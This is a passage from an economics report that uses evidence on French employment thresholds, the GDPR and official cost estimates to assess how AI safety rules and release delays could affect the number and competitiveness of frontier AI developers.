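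Garicano and colleagues had data on some 200,000 manufacturing firms a year, which let them use three features of the size distribution: a bulge just below 50 employees, a valley just above 50, and the number of firms at all larger sizes. A fixed cost creates the bulge and the valley but does not make firms that cross the threshold any smaller, because their cost of hiring another worker stays the same. A cost for each worker makes every firm above the threshold smaller, so there are fewer firms than expected even at 500 or 1,000 employees.

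The size of that shortfall gives the cost per worker. Suppose that the number of firms with n employees is proportional to n^(−β) when there is no rule. If the rule multiplies the cost of labour by τ, the number of firms at each size well above the line changes by a factor of

τ^(−(β − 1)/(1 − θ)),

where θ measures how strongly output rises with the number of workers. Garicano and colleagues use θ = 0.8. With β = 2 as an illustration, a shortfall of 11% implies that τ is about 1.023, or a tax of 2.3% on labour. This happens to be the same as their estimate from the actual data. They found that the cost per worker mattered more than the fixed cost.

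The estimate depends on the assumption that the power law would have continued unbroken past 50 employees. Other influences could make large firms rarer in France, and the calculation would include their effects in the estimated tax. The bulge of firms just below 50 employees is harder to attribute to anything other than the regulation.

The rule costs the French economy an estimated 3.4% of GDP, mainly because wages cannot fall enough to prevent higher unemployment. If wages were fully flexible, the loss would be 1.3%. Small firms gain because wages still fall somewhat and they are exempt from the duties.

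Listed companies in the United States also face thresholds. Some duties under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened controls on company accounts, depend on the market value of the shares held by outside investors. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2020) found that companies bunched below such thresholds. It concluded that the costs did more to discourage companies from listing than to drive listed companies away, but explained only a small part of the long decline in the number of listed companies.

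### Entry and growth

A threshold above the size of a typical entrant spares new firms when they start, but it can still discourage them from growing. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied this effect in 182,347 French firms between 1994 and 2007. The share of firms with a patent rose almost in a straight line with firm size, dipped just below 50 employees, and then rose more slowly.

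In their model, a firm innovates to add product lines, each of which earns the same profit. Once it has n lines it reaches the threshold, and the rule takes a share τ of its entire profit. Adding the last line before the threshold would normally raise profit by 1 unit, from n − 1 to n. With the rule, profit rises only to n(1 − τ), a gain of

1 − nτ.

In the paper's calibration, n is about 14.3 and τ is 2.6%, so the gain is 0.63. A 2.6% tax on profit therefore reduces the reward for crossing the threshold by 37%. Innovation per product line varies with the square of the reward in this calibration, so it falls by about 60% at firms at the threshold and by 5% at larger firms.

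The 2.6% estimate is imprecise. It comes from the difference between how fast patenting rises with size below the threshold (a slope of 1.80) and above it (1.71). That difference of 0.09 is smaller than the standard error of the first slope, which is 0.105. Other versions of the estimate ranged from 1% to 5%.

A separate test gives better evidence that the threshold affects innovation. Aghion and colleagues studied 20,640 exporting manufacturers and measured changes in foreign demand for the products each firm already sold abroad. A 10% increase in a firm's market led to about 1.1% more patents on average. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded significantly less than others. Differences in demand are unlikely to explain this, because the test compares firms of different sizes facing the same increase in their markets.

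Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rule reduces French innovation by 5.7%, mostly because existing firms innovate less. The loss was confined to incremental patents. A firm has less reason to worry about the threshold if it expects an innovation to take it well past 50 employees.

The three threshold models differ in their predictions about entry. Garicano and colleagues predict more small firms, because lower wages make starting a business more attractive. Aghion and colleagues predict fewer, because incumbents that innovate less push out fewer rivals, which leaves less room for newcomers. Alvero and colleagues predict slightly fewer banks. All three derive these predictions from assumptions about the market and do not compare entry with and without the rule, so their evidence about entry is much weaker than their evidence about growth.

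The French wage effect would be unlikely to help AI start-ups, because a reporting duty will hardly make the largest developers cut their computing purchases or hiring enough to lower computing prices or engineers' wages.

### Could bunching reveal the cost of AI rules?

The American state laws set one threshold at $500 million in revenue and another at 10^26 training operations. Bunching would be hard to detect at the revenue threshold, both because few companies are near it and because a fast-growing developer can pass it quickly. The average bank in Alvero and colleagues' data grew by 7.7% a year before Dodd-Frank, so it took about 17 months to go from $9 billion to $10 billion. A developer whose revenue triples every year goes from $450 million to $500 million in five weeks.

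The laws also count revenue for a whole calendar year. A developer might report $200 million one year and $600 million the next, and never appear near the line. With revenue tripling each year, only about one developer in ten would ever report a figure between $450 million and $500 million:

ln(500/450)/ln 3 ≈ 0.10.

Finding no bunching there would be little evidence of how large the cost is. Suppose crossing the line costs $2 million a year, the cost of the hypothetical compliance team in earlier sections, and a developer keeps 20% of its additional revenue as profit. A developer that held its revenue at $500 million instead of tripling it would lose $200 million in profit to save $2 million, so it would cross the line even if compliance cost fifty times as much.

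The computing threshold is more promising because a developer decides in advance how much computing to use to train a model. A developer that planned to use slightly more than 10^26 operations could stop just short of that and probably lose little performance. A company that already earns billions in another field has the most reason to do this, because a start-up with little revenue would avoid only the light duties.

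But outsiders usually have to estimate how much computing a model used, and errors in those estimates can hide bunching. In a simulation by Garicano and colleagues, the bulge at 50 employees almost disappeared when a typical error reached a factor of about 1.6. A study of AI models would therefore need developers' own records. It would also need many more models near the threshold than Epoch AI had counted by May 2026. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations may offer a better test, because more models are near it and the duties above it are heavier for a developer with little revenue.

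Even with good data, the bank formula could overstate the cost. It assumes that a firm gives up profit by staying below a size threshold. A developer that can get similar performance by deriving a small model from a larger one gives up much less, so a large cluster of models below 10^26 operations might form because the rule is easy to avoid rather than because it is expensive to follow.

For the revenue threshold, it is more useful to compare the compliance cost with the profit a developer would gain by growing past it. With the same 20% margin, a developer that would grow from $500 million to $550 million gains $10 million a year, and a $2 million compliance cost takes a fifth of that. For a developer that would triple its revenue, the same cost takes 1% of the gain. The current duties are therefore more likely to hold back a slow-growing specialist than a fast-growing challenger to the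 leaders. A duty costing $75 million a year would take more than the specialist's entire gain and 38% of the challenger's.

Counting start-ups would miss this effect, because the number of developers below the threshold could rise while frontier development became more concentrated. This could happen if few of them went on to compete with the leaders, or if larger companies bought them first. An acquirer that already has a compliance team can avoid paying for a second one, although a saving of $2 million is unlikely to be the deciding factor in a purchase worth billions.

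## The European privacy law and digital firms

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018, two years after the EU enacted it. It covers companies in the EU and foreign companies that serve people there. These companies need a lawful reason to use personal data, and they must secure it, keep records of its use, report breaches, and correct or delete it on request. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is larger.

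Of the well-studied rules, the European privacy law most resembles an AI law. It applies to software companies, and it took effect on the same day for app stores, web advertising, cloud computing and venture capital. The economist Diego Jiménez Hernández estimates that it affects more than 20 million firms and notes that it has no size threshold. Because the law covers so many firms, it is hard to find unaffected ones for comparison.

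The GDPR could weaken competition by imposing fixed compliance costs, such as the salary of a data protection officer. It could also restrict access to data, an input that firms relying on targeted advertising need to earn revenue. And it could lead business customers to choose large suppliers, if they think a well-known company is less likely to get them into legal trouble. Studies of the GDPR often measure these effects together, but an AI safety rule might cause one without the others.

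### Apps that left and apps that never appeared

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. The store had 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and about a third fewer a year later. The number of apps leaving the store rose from around 100,000 a quarter to 600,000 when the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47%.

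The main evidence that the GDPR caused the departures is their timing. In the following year 42% of apps from EU developers left the store, but so did 38% to 50% of apps from six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. Janßen and colleagues take this as a sign of how far the law reached beyond Europe, but we would see the same pattern if something else had removed apps worldwide.

A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) suggests that Google's removal of outdated apps might explain the fall in the number of apps around the time of the GDPR. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to support a recent enough version of Android. It then removed those that developers had not updated, in its store's first large clean-up in ten years. Nearly 117,000 apps disappeared on a single day in March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed outdated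 apps, and its store shrank by only about a tenth in the quarters after the law.

Apps that asked for sensitive data, such as a user's location or contacts, were about twice as likely as others to leave within a quarter (29.7% against 15.6%), which is consistent with an effect of the privacy law. But the rate for the other apps was still roughly four times the normal rate, so the fixed cost of compliance or Google's clean-up must have removed many of these apps too. The data cannot show how many departures were due to each.

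The evidence on entry is stronger, because the number of new apps also fell by about half on Apple's store, where Google's clean-up cannot explain the drop. But this is still only a before-and-after comparison, and entry began to fall before May 2018, which could reflect either developers preparing for the law or a general slowdown. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers in 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These answers link some of the losses directly to the law, though they come only from developers who were still in business.

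### Whether the missing apps mattered

The apps that left accounted for only about 3% of usage, so most users probably lost little. Users also gained some privacy. The share of new apps asking for sensitive data fell from about 50% to 44%, though part of the decline continued an earlier trend.

Some of the apps that never appeared might have become popular. If developers could predict success, a higher cost would stop only the apps that few people would have used, and usage of new apps would fall much less than entry. If developers could not predict success at all, the two would fall by the same percentage. Entry fell by 47.2%, and the share of usage going to each new group of apps fell by 45.3%, which is close to the second case. The number of new apps reaching 100,000 installations fell less, by 40%, so developers seem to have had a little foresight.

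Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps if developers cannot predict which apps will succeed, and 17.5% if developers can predict success as well as the installation figures imply. In both estimates, they attribute the whole fall in entry to the GDPR and leave out any value people place on privacy.

Entry into the app market also seems unusually sensitive to cost. In the study's model of demand, removing 47% of apps raises the use of each remaining app by only about 31%, because most users of the removed apps do not switch to another. A 31% rise in the cost of an app, relative to its revenue per user, is therefore enough to remove nearly half of all apps. In the Cournot model, where firms sell the same product and the remaining firms gain more of the customers of those that leave, a 31% rise in fixed cost lowers the number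 of firms plus one by only 13%. Frontier developers compete for many of the same customers, so their number would probably respond less than the number of apps did.

### The cost of holding data

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) has a better comparison group. It uses records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare firms that used data centres only in Europe with firms in the same industry that used them only in the United States. The two groups had followed similar trends before the GDPR. By the second year after it took effect, the European firms stored about a quarter less data than the American ones and used about 15% less computing.

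To turn this change into a cost, Demirer and colleagues looked at the balance between computing and data. When data becomes more expensive, a firm should use more computing for each unit of data it stores. In their model the ratio of computing C to data D is proportional to

[(1 + λ) × p_D / p_C]^σ,

where p_D and p_C are the cloud prices of data and computing, λ is the extra cost that the law adds to data, and σ measures how readily firms substitute one for the other. They estimated σ from firms' responses to changes in cloud prices, and found values of about 0.3 to 0.4 before the GDPR. At σ = 0.4, a 22.4% increase in the cost of data would raise the ratio by

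1.224^0.4 − 1 ≈ 8%.

One estimate, inferred from how firms responded to the GDPR, is that the law raised their cost of data by an average of 22.4%. The increase was 28.6% for the smallest fifth of firms and 14% for the largest fifth. This is evidence that a digital rule can cost small firms proportionally more, even when the cost grows with the amount of data a firm uses.

But the effect on a firm's total costs was small. In software, the higher cost of data raised the combined cost of data and computing by 5.3%. Those two inputs made up about 11.8% of a software firm's production costs, so total costs rose by

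0.053 × 0.118 ≈ 0.6%.

The increase was below 0.2% in services and manufacturing. The estimates for individual firms are noisy, and about 15% of them are negative. They also assume that European and American firms would have continued to follow similar trends without the law.

These figures leave out the fixed cost of compliance, which does not affect how much data a firm stores. Demirer and colleagues cite surveys in which total compliance costs ranged from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for the largest companies. The largest companies probably spent less relative to their revenue. The cloud data also cannot show the effect on entry, because the sample includes only firms that had used the provider for a full year before the law took effect.

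### Why websites kept the largest suppliers

Websites rely on outside companies to sell advertising, count visitors and host videos. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which of these suppliers more than 27,000 popular sites used, as seen by a visitor in France. They scanned the sites just before the GDPR took effect and 13 more times by early December 2018. The table shows the average number of suppliers per site and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, based on each supplier's share of all links between sites and suppliers. The set of sites varied slightly between scans.

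| | Just before | One week after | 27 weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers per site | 14.5 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Index, all suppliers | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| Index, advertising | 348 | 436 | 367 |
| Index, audience measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | 4,093 |
| Index, social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | 4,103 |

The index rose by 17% in a week because sites dropped small suppliers more often than large ones. If every supplier had lost the same percentage of its customers, the index would not have changed. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Calculated without Google and Facebook, the index fell from 46 to 43. These two companies also lost customers, but their competitors lost more. The share of sites using Facebook, for example, fell from 49.8% to 45.0%.

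The index rose by 25 points both on sites that used a standard tool to notify visitors or ask for consent and on sites that did not, so the websites' own choices were responsible. The data do not support the theory that large companies benefit because people are more willing to consent to a company they know. The index also rose by 19% among suppliers likely to use personal data and by only 6% among others, which suggests that legal caution played a part. Google's products may also have been better or more profitable for the sites, and the study cannot separate that explanation from a belief that Google was legally safer.

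Overall concentration had returned to its starting level by the end of the year, but remained 6% higher in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. This recovery is hard to interpret because the number of suppliers per site had been growing by about 6% a year before the GDPR and might have been higher without the law. Regulators also fined no one in this industry until December 2020, and websites may have gone back to their old suppliers once they saw little risk. A rule that regulators enforced from the start might have a more lasting effect.

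Sites with a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many suppliers as sites with a large share. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because the law's maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue, however little of it a site earns in Europe. An AI developer with few European customers would have a similar reason to be cautious or to stay out of Europe.

### Money for new companies

Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, studied the finance that start-ups need before they have revenue, using data on 97,717 deals in the United States and 24 EU countries between 2014 and 2019. According to NBER's summary of the paper, *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), after May 2018 the number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to deals in the United States. The amount invested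 fell by 13%, or about $1.6 billion a year.

A boom in American start-ups could account for part of that gap. But INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* describes an earlier study by three of the same economists, which also found fewer deals in the EU than in the rest of the world during the law's first year.

The 2025 paper found no significant fall in deals by European investors. If the GDPR had simply made European start-ups less profitable, European investors should have made fewer deals too. It seems more likely that American investors found the legal risk hard to judge from a distance. After the law, they chose ventures closer to home and more often joined deals that a European investor led. In a revised version of the paper, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) likewise report that American investors were less likely to lead a group of investors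 or to invest alone.

The decline was largest for companies whose business depended on data, and larger for companies raising money for the first time than for those that had done so before. This is the best evidence from the GDPR that a rule can keep out newcomers by reducing their funding. The effect weakened over time, which suggests that investors learned to work with the law. Two of the economists, Jia and Wagman, received support from the Data Catalyst Institute, an American technology policy group.

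Patents give a more favourable picture of innovation. Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, found no absolute fall in EU patent applications after the GDPR. Applications for privacy technology fell relative to other countries, but the number of high-quality ones rose. Growth may still have slowed, and a total count does not show how many patents came from new companies.

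### Which effects an AI safety rule would share

Almost any AI safety rule has a fixed cost, but the comparison with apps greatly exaggerates its likely effect at the frontier. In the survey, the figure for small and medium-sized businesses was $1.7 million. That is more than most small apps could earn, but a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

Whether firms lose an input depends on what the rule restricts. The American state laws do not limit what data or how much computing a developer may use, so they should not have this effect, but a cap on the size of training runs would. European firms that cut back on data also cut back on computing, so a limit on one input can reduce the use of another. Data protection law also applies to AI developers, and Tomić and Dragičević mention that Meta and Apple have blamed EU rules in connection with AI releases in Europe.

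Customers are likely to favour large suppliers when the customers could share the blame for a supplier's mistake. Under the GDPR, a website needs a legal basis for passing its visitors' data to an advertising company, so it has reason to care whether that company complies. The state AI laws place their duties on the developer, so a bank that uses a small developer's model does not need a safety framework of its own. Under an approval system, customers could still favour large developers if they feared that a regulator might withdraw a small developer's model after they had built products on it. A trusted outside audit could weaken that preference.

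The GDPR also had no exemption like those in the state laws. It applied to one-person app developers and start-ups raising their first funding, and many of the losses in these studies fell on such firms. The state laws would exempt comparable AI companies from most or all of their requirements. The GDPR evidence is therefore more relevant to the European AI Act and to any future rule that dropped the American exemptions.

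## What AI safety rules cost a frontier developer

In the free-entry model, the effect of a compliance cost depends on its size relative to the other fixed costs of entry. Applying the model to AI therefore requires estimates of what a safety rule adds to a developer's costs and what the developer spends on everything else. A share-sale filing now gives a fair idea of that other spending for one leading company. Most estimates of compliance costs are forecasts made before the rules took effect.

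### Which costs are fixed

| Cost | Example | How it grows |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | A safety framework, a report on each model | Mostly fixed for each firm or model |
| Testing and outside audit | Checking whether a model could help someone build a weapon | Fixed for each model, but higher for more capable ones |
| Security | Protecting model weights from theft | Partly fixed, partly with the number of machines |
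| Staff | Compliance officers, training, a channel for whistleblowers | A fixed core, plus some growth with headcount |
| Legal exposure | Fines, lawsuits, legal advice | Depends on how the law sets the fine |
| Delay | Waiting for approval or for a set period | With the money tied up in the model and the sales it would have made |

Security costs may be the hardest of these to estimate. Belfield (2024) reported in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no AI company had reached the third of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, at which a company can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. Requiring this level could cost developers far more than a reporting duty does.

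Some security costs would also grow with the amount of computing. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, cite an estimate that quality rules add 23% to the cost of concrete in nuclear power plants and 41% to the cost of steel. If security rules added 1% to the price of computing, a developer spending $5 billion on computing would pay an extra $50 million and one spending $100 million would pay an extra $1 million, the same share of their computing budgets.

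SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The vetoed SB 1047 would have tied the cap to a model's computing cost, at 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, the maximum fine would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one.

### Work a developer would do anyway

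The compliance cost of a safety rule includes only the cost of work it adds to what a developer already does. For example, a model card that contains the required information satisfies SB 53's reporting duty, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). A developer that already has such a card therefore spends almost nothing extra to meet that duty.

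The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compared a draft of the European code's safety measures with public documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. It found relevant passages in the companies' documents but does not treat them as evidence of legal compliance. A company may also do less than it describes, in which case complying with the code would cost it more than its documents suggest.

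What a company would spend without the law can also change. Suppose a company has a one in five chance of cutting a $10 million testing programme next year because a rival has pulled ahead. A law that makes the programme compulsory costs the company an expected $2 million, although its spending would probably not change. Some companies may also have started testing because they expected regulation, so part of their seemingly voluntary spending would be a compliance cost.

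### Official figures and language-model estimates

In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule for companies that trained models with more than 10^26 operations or owned very large computing clusters. They would have had to notify the department every quarter and answer its questions about testing and security within 30 days. The department estimated that this would take all new respondents together 5,000 hours of work a year (Federal Register, 2024). It expected zero to 15 companies to qualify, all well funded.

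Divided among 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about $67,000 a year at an assumed $200 an hour. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that several trade associations objected that the figure was far too low. The head of Pundi X, which helps shops accept cryptocurrency, put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year, but Pundi X is not a frontier developer.

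California's official cost estimates for its automated-decision rules cover businesses that use AI or process personal data, not the developers of frontier models. State-commissioned economists estimated, after asking people in industry, that a risk assessment would take 120 hours. At a blended wage of $56.40 an hour, that comes to $6,768 per business. For the rules on automated decisions, they assumed 240 to 360 hours of programming at $91.14 an hour, or about $22,000 to $33,000. They expected costs in later years to be 15–30% of first-year costs. The statewide totals run to hundreds of millions of dollars because as many as 52,326 businesses might have to comply, and they are of little use for estimating the cost to a company such as OpenAI.

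Rinehart, who works at the American Enterprise Institute, asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours. The table compares their first-year estimates with the official figures.

| Rule | Applies to | Official hours | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting rule | Frontier developers and owners of very large clusters | 333 | 280 | 1,140 and 380 |
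| California risk assessment | Businesses that process personal data | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California automated decisions | Businesses that use AI for significant decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–640 and 480–730 |

Rinehart takes the chatbots' generally higher answers as a sign that officials underestimate compliance costs. This may be true, but the chatbots are poor evidence for it. They had no records from companies that had followed the rules, and they may agree with one another because they were trained on similar text. Their answers for the US rule differ by a factor of four. The official figure of 333 hours per company is also based on 15 companies. If only five had qualified, it would have been 1,000 hours, close to Claude's answer.

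Rinehart's *The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill* (2025) later applied the method to a broader California bill about automated decisions. Its estimates of one company's ten-year costs ranged from $620,000 to $8.3 million. The chatbots used different wages as well as different hours, and some made arithmetic mistakes.

The same article does estimate frontier developers' compliance time under New York's RAISE Act, as the bill stood in June 2025. The chatbots' answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $200 an hour, the first year would cost between $214,000 and $562,000. Even if the true cost were ten times the upper estimate, it would be less than $6 million.

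Official estimates have also been wrong in both directions. Rinehart cites a 2018 federal review of 200 paperwork estimates, which found that one was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

O'Keefe and Frazier quote a better-supported estimate by the economists Francesco Trebbi and Miao Ben Zhang, that the average American firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on tasks related to regulation. This estimate covers every kind of regulation and firms in general, so it does not measure what an AI safety law adds. Labour is also a small part of a frontier developer's spending. If it were 10%, spending 1.34% of it on regulation would make up about 0.13% of total costs.

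### An itemised estimate

The most detailed estimate for makers of large models is *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. The analysis costed a strict draft of the European law and counted only work beyond what developers already did. It assumed that each model would need five extra staff for at least three months, at San Francisco salaries. It based the cost of outside testing on interviews and on prices in other regulated industries, and took the cost of documentation and quality management from the European Commission's assessment.

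| | Model trained with 10^24 operations | Model trained with 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| Outside testing | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total compliance cost | €0.82 million | €1.41 million |
| Development cost | €61 million | €1,993 million |
| Compliance as a share of development | 1.34% | 0.07% |

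Development cost rises 33-fold between the two columns, while compliance cost rises only 1.7-fold. By this estimate, compliance is close to a fixed cost, and relative to development cost it is almost twenty times higher for the smaller model.

The very low share for the larger model depends on which expenses count as development. The Future Society included the full purchase price of the chips because it considered raising the capital the hard part. O'Keefe and Frazier put the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations at roughly $100 million in 2023. The same compliance cost would be about 1.4% of that figure, treating a euro as a dollar. For a developer that buys its chips and uses them for several models, the share would be somewhere in between.

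The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules while the EU was still negotiating the law, so a low cost estimate helped its case. It made fairly generous assumptions about staff, but it was estimating the cost of work that nobody had yet done.

Companies can badly underestimate compliance costs. PerceptIn, a small self-driving company, budgeted $10,000 for dealing with regulators before a pilot project in a European city and eventually spent $200,000, according to the Kennedy School Review's *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back*. The article, which draws on first-hand experience at the company, gives an average compliance cost of $344,000 per deployment, compared with about $150,000 for research and development. PerceptIn was not a frontier developer, and its count of compliance costs was broad, including a $500,000 promotional effort in Japan, part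 of which a new company might have paid for anyway. But its experience shows that compliance can cost more than twice as much as research and development when development is cheap and every city has its own rules.

### Evidence since the laws took effect

Little information has emerged about what developers spend on compliance. SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, and the European Commission could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 lists costs to the state, such as running a public computing cluster and enforcing the whistleblower rules, which cannot be used to estimate a developer's costs.

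Outside testing has no settled price either. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, sought about $5 million for each of its three main areas of work in 2026 (*November 2025 progress report*, 2025). The total of $15 million is a research budget, so it probably exceeds what a routine audit of one company would cost. But audits may not become routine soon. Models are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, and auditors will have to keep paying for new tests. The six companies that have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 will soon learn the price, but they may not publish it.

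Company accounts may never show compliance costs. According to the Kennedy School Review, a company need not report them separately unless they are material, meaning large enough to matter to investors. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), so its operating costs were about $17.6 billion. A compliance bill of $50 million would have been 0.3% of that.

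### Compliance cost against development cost

Anthropic's computing costs are far larger than the cost of complying with safety rules. Rijo (2026) reports, in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, that about $5 billion of short-term computing turned the company's second-quarter operating profit into the third-quarter loss, and that it had committed to spend $895.4 billion on future computing. Anthropic is offering 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56–63 billion before expenses, according to the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). An entrant would not need to match all this, since much of the computing serves customers, but it would probably need billions of dollars to compete with the leaders.

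The cases below use three levels of annual compliance cost:

- **Low, $0.2 million.** This is the chatbots' lowest first-year estimate for the RAISE Act, at the assumed $200 an hour.
- **Middle, $5 million.** This is the invented $2 million compliance team from earlier sections plus an assumed $3 million for testing and audits.
- **High, $50 million.** This assumes $15 million for outside testing, as much as METR sought for all its main work, and $35 million for security and staff.

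If R is the compliance cost and K the developer's other fixed costs, the free-entry formula implies that the number of firms plus one falls by

1 − 1/√(1 + R/K).

Each cell gives the ratio R/K, followed by this fall. The three values of K are also assumptions. The first is close to the 2023 cost of training a model with 10^26 operations, and the other two represent more ambitious entrants.

| Compliance cost a year | K = $100 million | K = $1 billion | K = $10 billion |
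|---|---|---|---|
| Low: $0.2 million | 0.2%; 0.1% | 0.02%; 0.01% | 0.002%; 0.001% |
| Middle: $5 million | 5%; 2.4% | 0.5%; 0.25% | 0.05%; 0.025% |
| High: $50 million | 50%; 18% | 5%; 2.4% | 0.5%; 0.25% |

In a market with five developers, a fall of 2.4% is equivalent to losing about a seventh of a firm, or to a one in seven chance of losing a whole firm. A fall of 18% is equivalent to losing slightly more than one firm. Belfield expected compliance to be a small fraction of development cost but gave no figures. The table supports this for any developer that spends $1 billion or more.

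The worrying case is a compliance cost of $50 million for a developer that spends $100 million. The American state laws would cost such a developer far less, because it would usually have less than $500 million in revenue and owe only the light duties. The European rules have no revenue threshold, and a strict reading of them could bring the cost closer to $50 million. So could a future American law that required expensive security of every frontier developer.

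### What a wait of 60 to 90 days would cost

Delay can cost a developer far more than paperwork. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a federal report which found that an environmental impact statement, the study an American agency must complete before approving a major project, cost between $250,000 and $2 million and took an average of 1,675 days, or about four and a half years. A developer with billions invested in a project would probably care more about the delay than about the $2 million.

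A developer that must wait 60 to 90 days before releasing a finished model still has to pay for the capital it has spent, and some of its staff and machines may generate no revenue in the meantime. The table shows what this delay would cost two hypothetical developers. The large one has older models to sell and can use its spare computing to serve customers, while the small one has no other product.

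| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the finished model (assumed) | $5 billion | $100 million |
| Annual cost of capital (assumed) | 12% | 25% |
| Capital cost of the wait | $99–148 million | $4–6 million |
| Idle staff and computing (assumed) | None | $10 million a month, or $20–30 million |
| Total | $99–148 million | $24–36 million |
| Total as a share of the model's cost | 2–3% | 24–36% |

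The large developer pays more in dollars, but the small one loses a share of its spending about twelve times as large, and must find the money before it has any sales. For both, the wait costs several times as much as the $5 million of compliance work in the middle case. If every developer were like the small one, the formula would give a 10–14% fall in the number of firms plus one, compared with 2.4% for the compliance work.

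The assumption about spare computing matters a lot. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an illustration in which a developer that slows its research cuts the share of its computing used to improve capabilities from 66% to 20%, and uses 51% to serve customers. Anthropic's purchases of short-term computing suggest that a popular developer could easily use the machines freed up by a wait. A small developer with few customers could not, but if it rented computing by the month, it could reduce its losses by not paying for it during the wait.

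Lost sales could add much more. A developer with revenue of $17 billion a quarter that lost 5% of it during a wait of 60 to 90 days would forgo about $550–830 million in sales. In the earlier example of a model that sells for a year before a better one displaces it, the same wait would remove 16–25% of the selling time if it did not also delay the better model. That would lower the number of firms plus one by 9–13%, compared with 0.25% for the middle compliance cost when other fixed costs are $1 billion.

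One current proposal would let a developer release its new model at once, but make it wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would not reduce sales of the finished model. But if a developer now produces a new model every six months and stops work on the next one during the wait, its cycle would lengthen to eight or nine months. It would lose less time if its researchers could continue with an older model. A developer behind the leaders might not have to wait at all if its model was not much stronger than existing ones. The rule could therefore help followers catch up, unlike a wait before release that applied to everyone.

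Either wait would delay a release less if the developer already tests its models beforehand. A developer that already spends 45 days on testing would lose only 15 more days to a 60-day rule.

### Letting AI do the compliance work

O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation, expect AI to make many compliance tasks much cheaper. An AI agent could test other models for dangerous capabilities, search for security flaws, write transparency reports, track changes in the law and answer regulators' questions. These costs are largely fixed, so small developers would gain the most relative to their size. If AI made the $2 million compliance team 90% cheaper, the middle case would fall from $5 million to $3.2 million. With $100 million in other costs per developer, compliance would then reduce the number of firms plus one by 1.6% instead of 2.4%.

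The savings would come too late for a developer that had to comply before the tools existed. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that brings a rule into force only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. Their example is a law against exporting the weights of a model that would make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. Human experts now do much of the testing for this, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. The law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test existed which

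- wrongly flagged no more than 1% of harmless models and missed no more than 1% of dangerous ones,
- was available to every regulated company on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per model, and
- produced a summary that a person could review.

This clause would limit how much any company pays, whereas a computing or revenue threshold limits which companies pay. It would answer much of the objection that compliance costs deter entry, at least for testing. But a harmful capability might arrive before the tool that can detect it, in which case the law would not yet be in effect when it was most needed. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge this, and also point out that someone could use the automated test to train a model to be dangerous. Regulators would also have to estimate in advance how much the tools would save, which is difficult when present compliance costs are so uncertain.

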